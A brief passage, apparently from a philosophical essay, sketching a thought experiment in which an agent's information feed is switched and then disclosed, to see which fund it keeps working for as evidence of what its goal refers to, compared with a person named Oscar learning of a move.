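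An experiment on this kind of change would have to switch the source of the feed while keeping everything the agent saw the same. The experimenters could later tell the agent about the switch and see which fund it went on working for. Its choice would be some evidence of what its goal was tied to, although, like Oscar's reaction to the news of his move, the choice might depend on how they described the switch.
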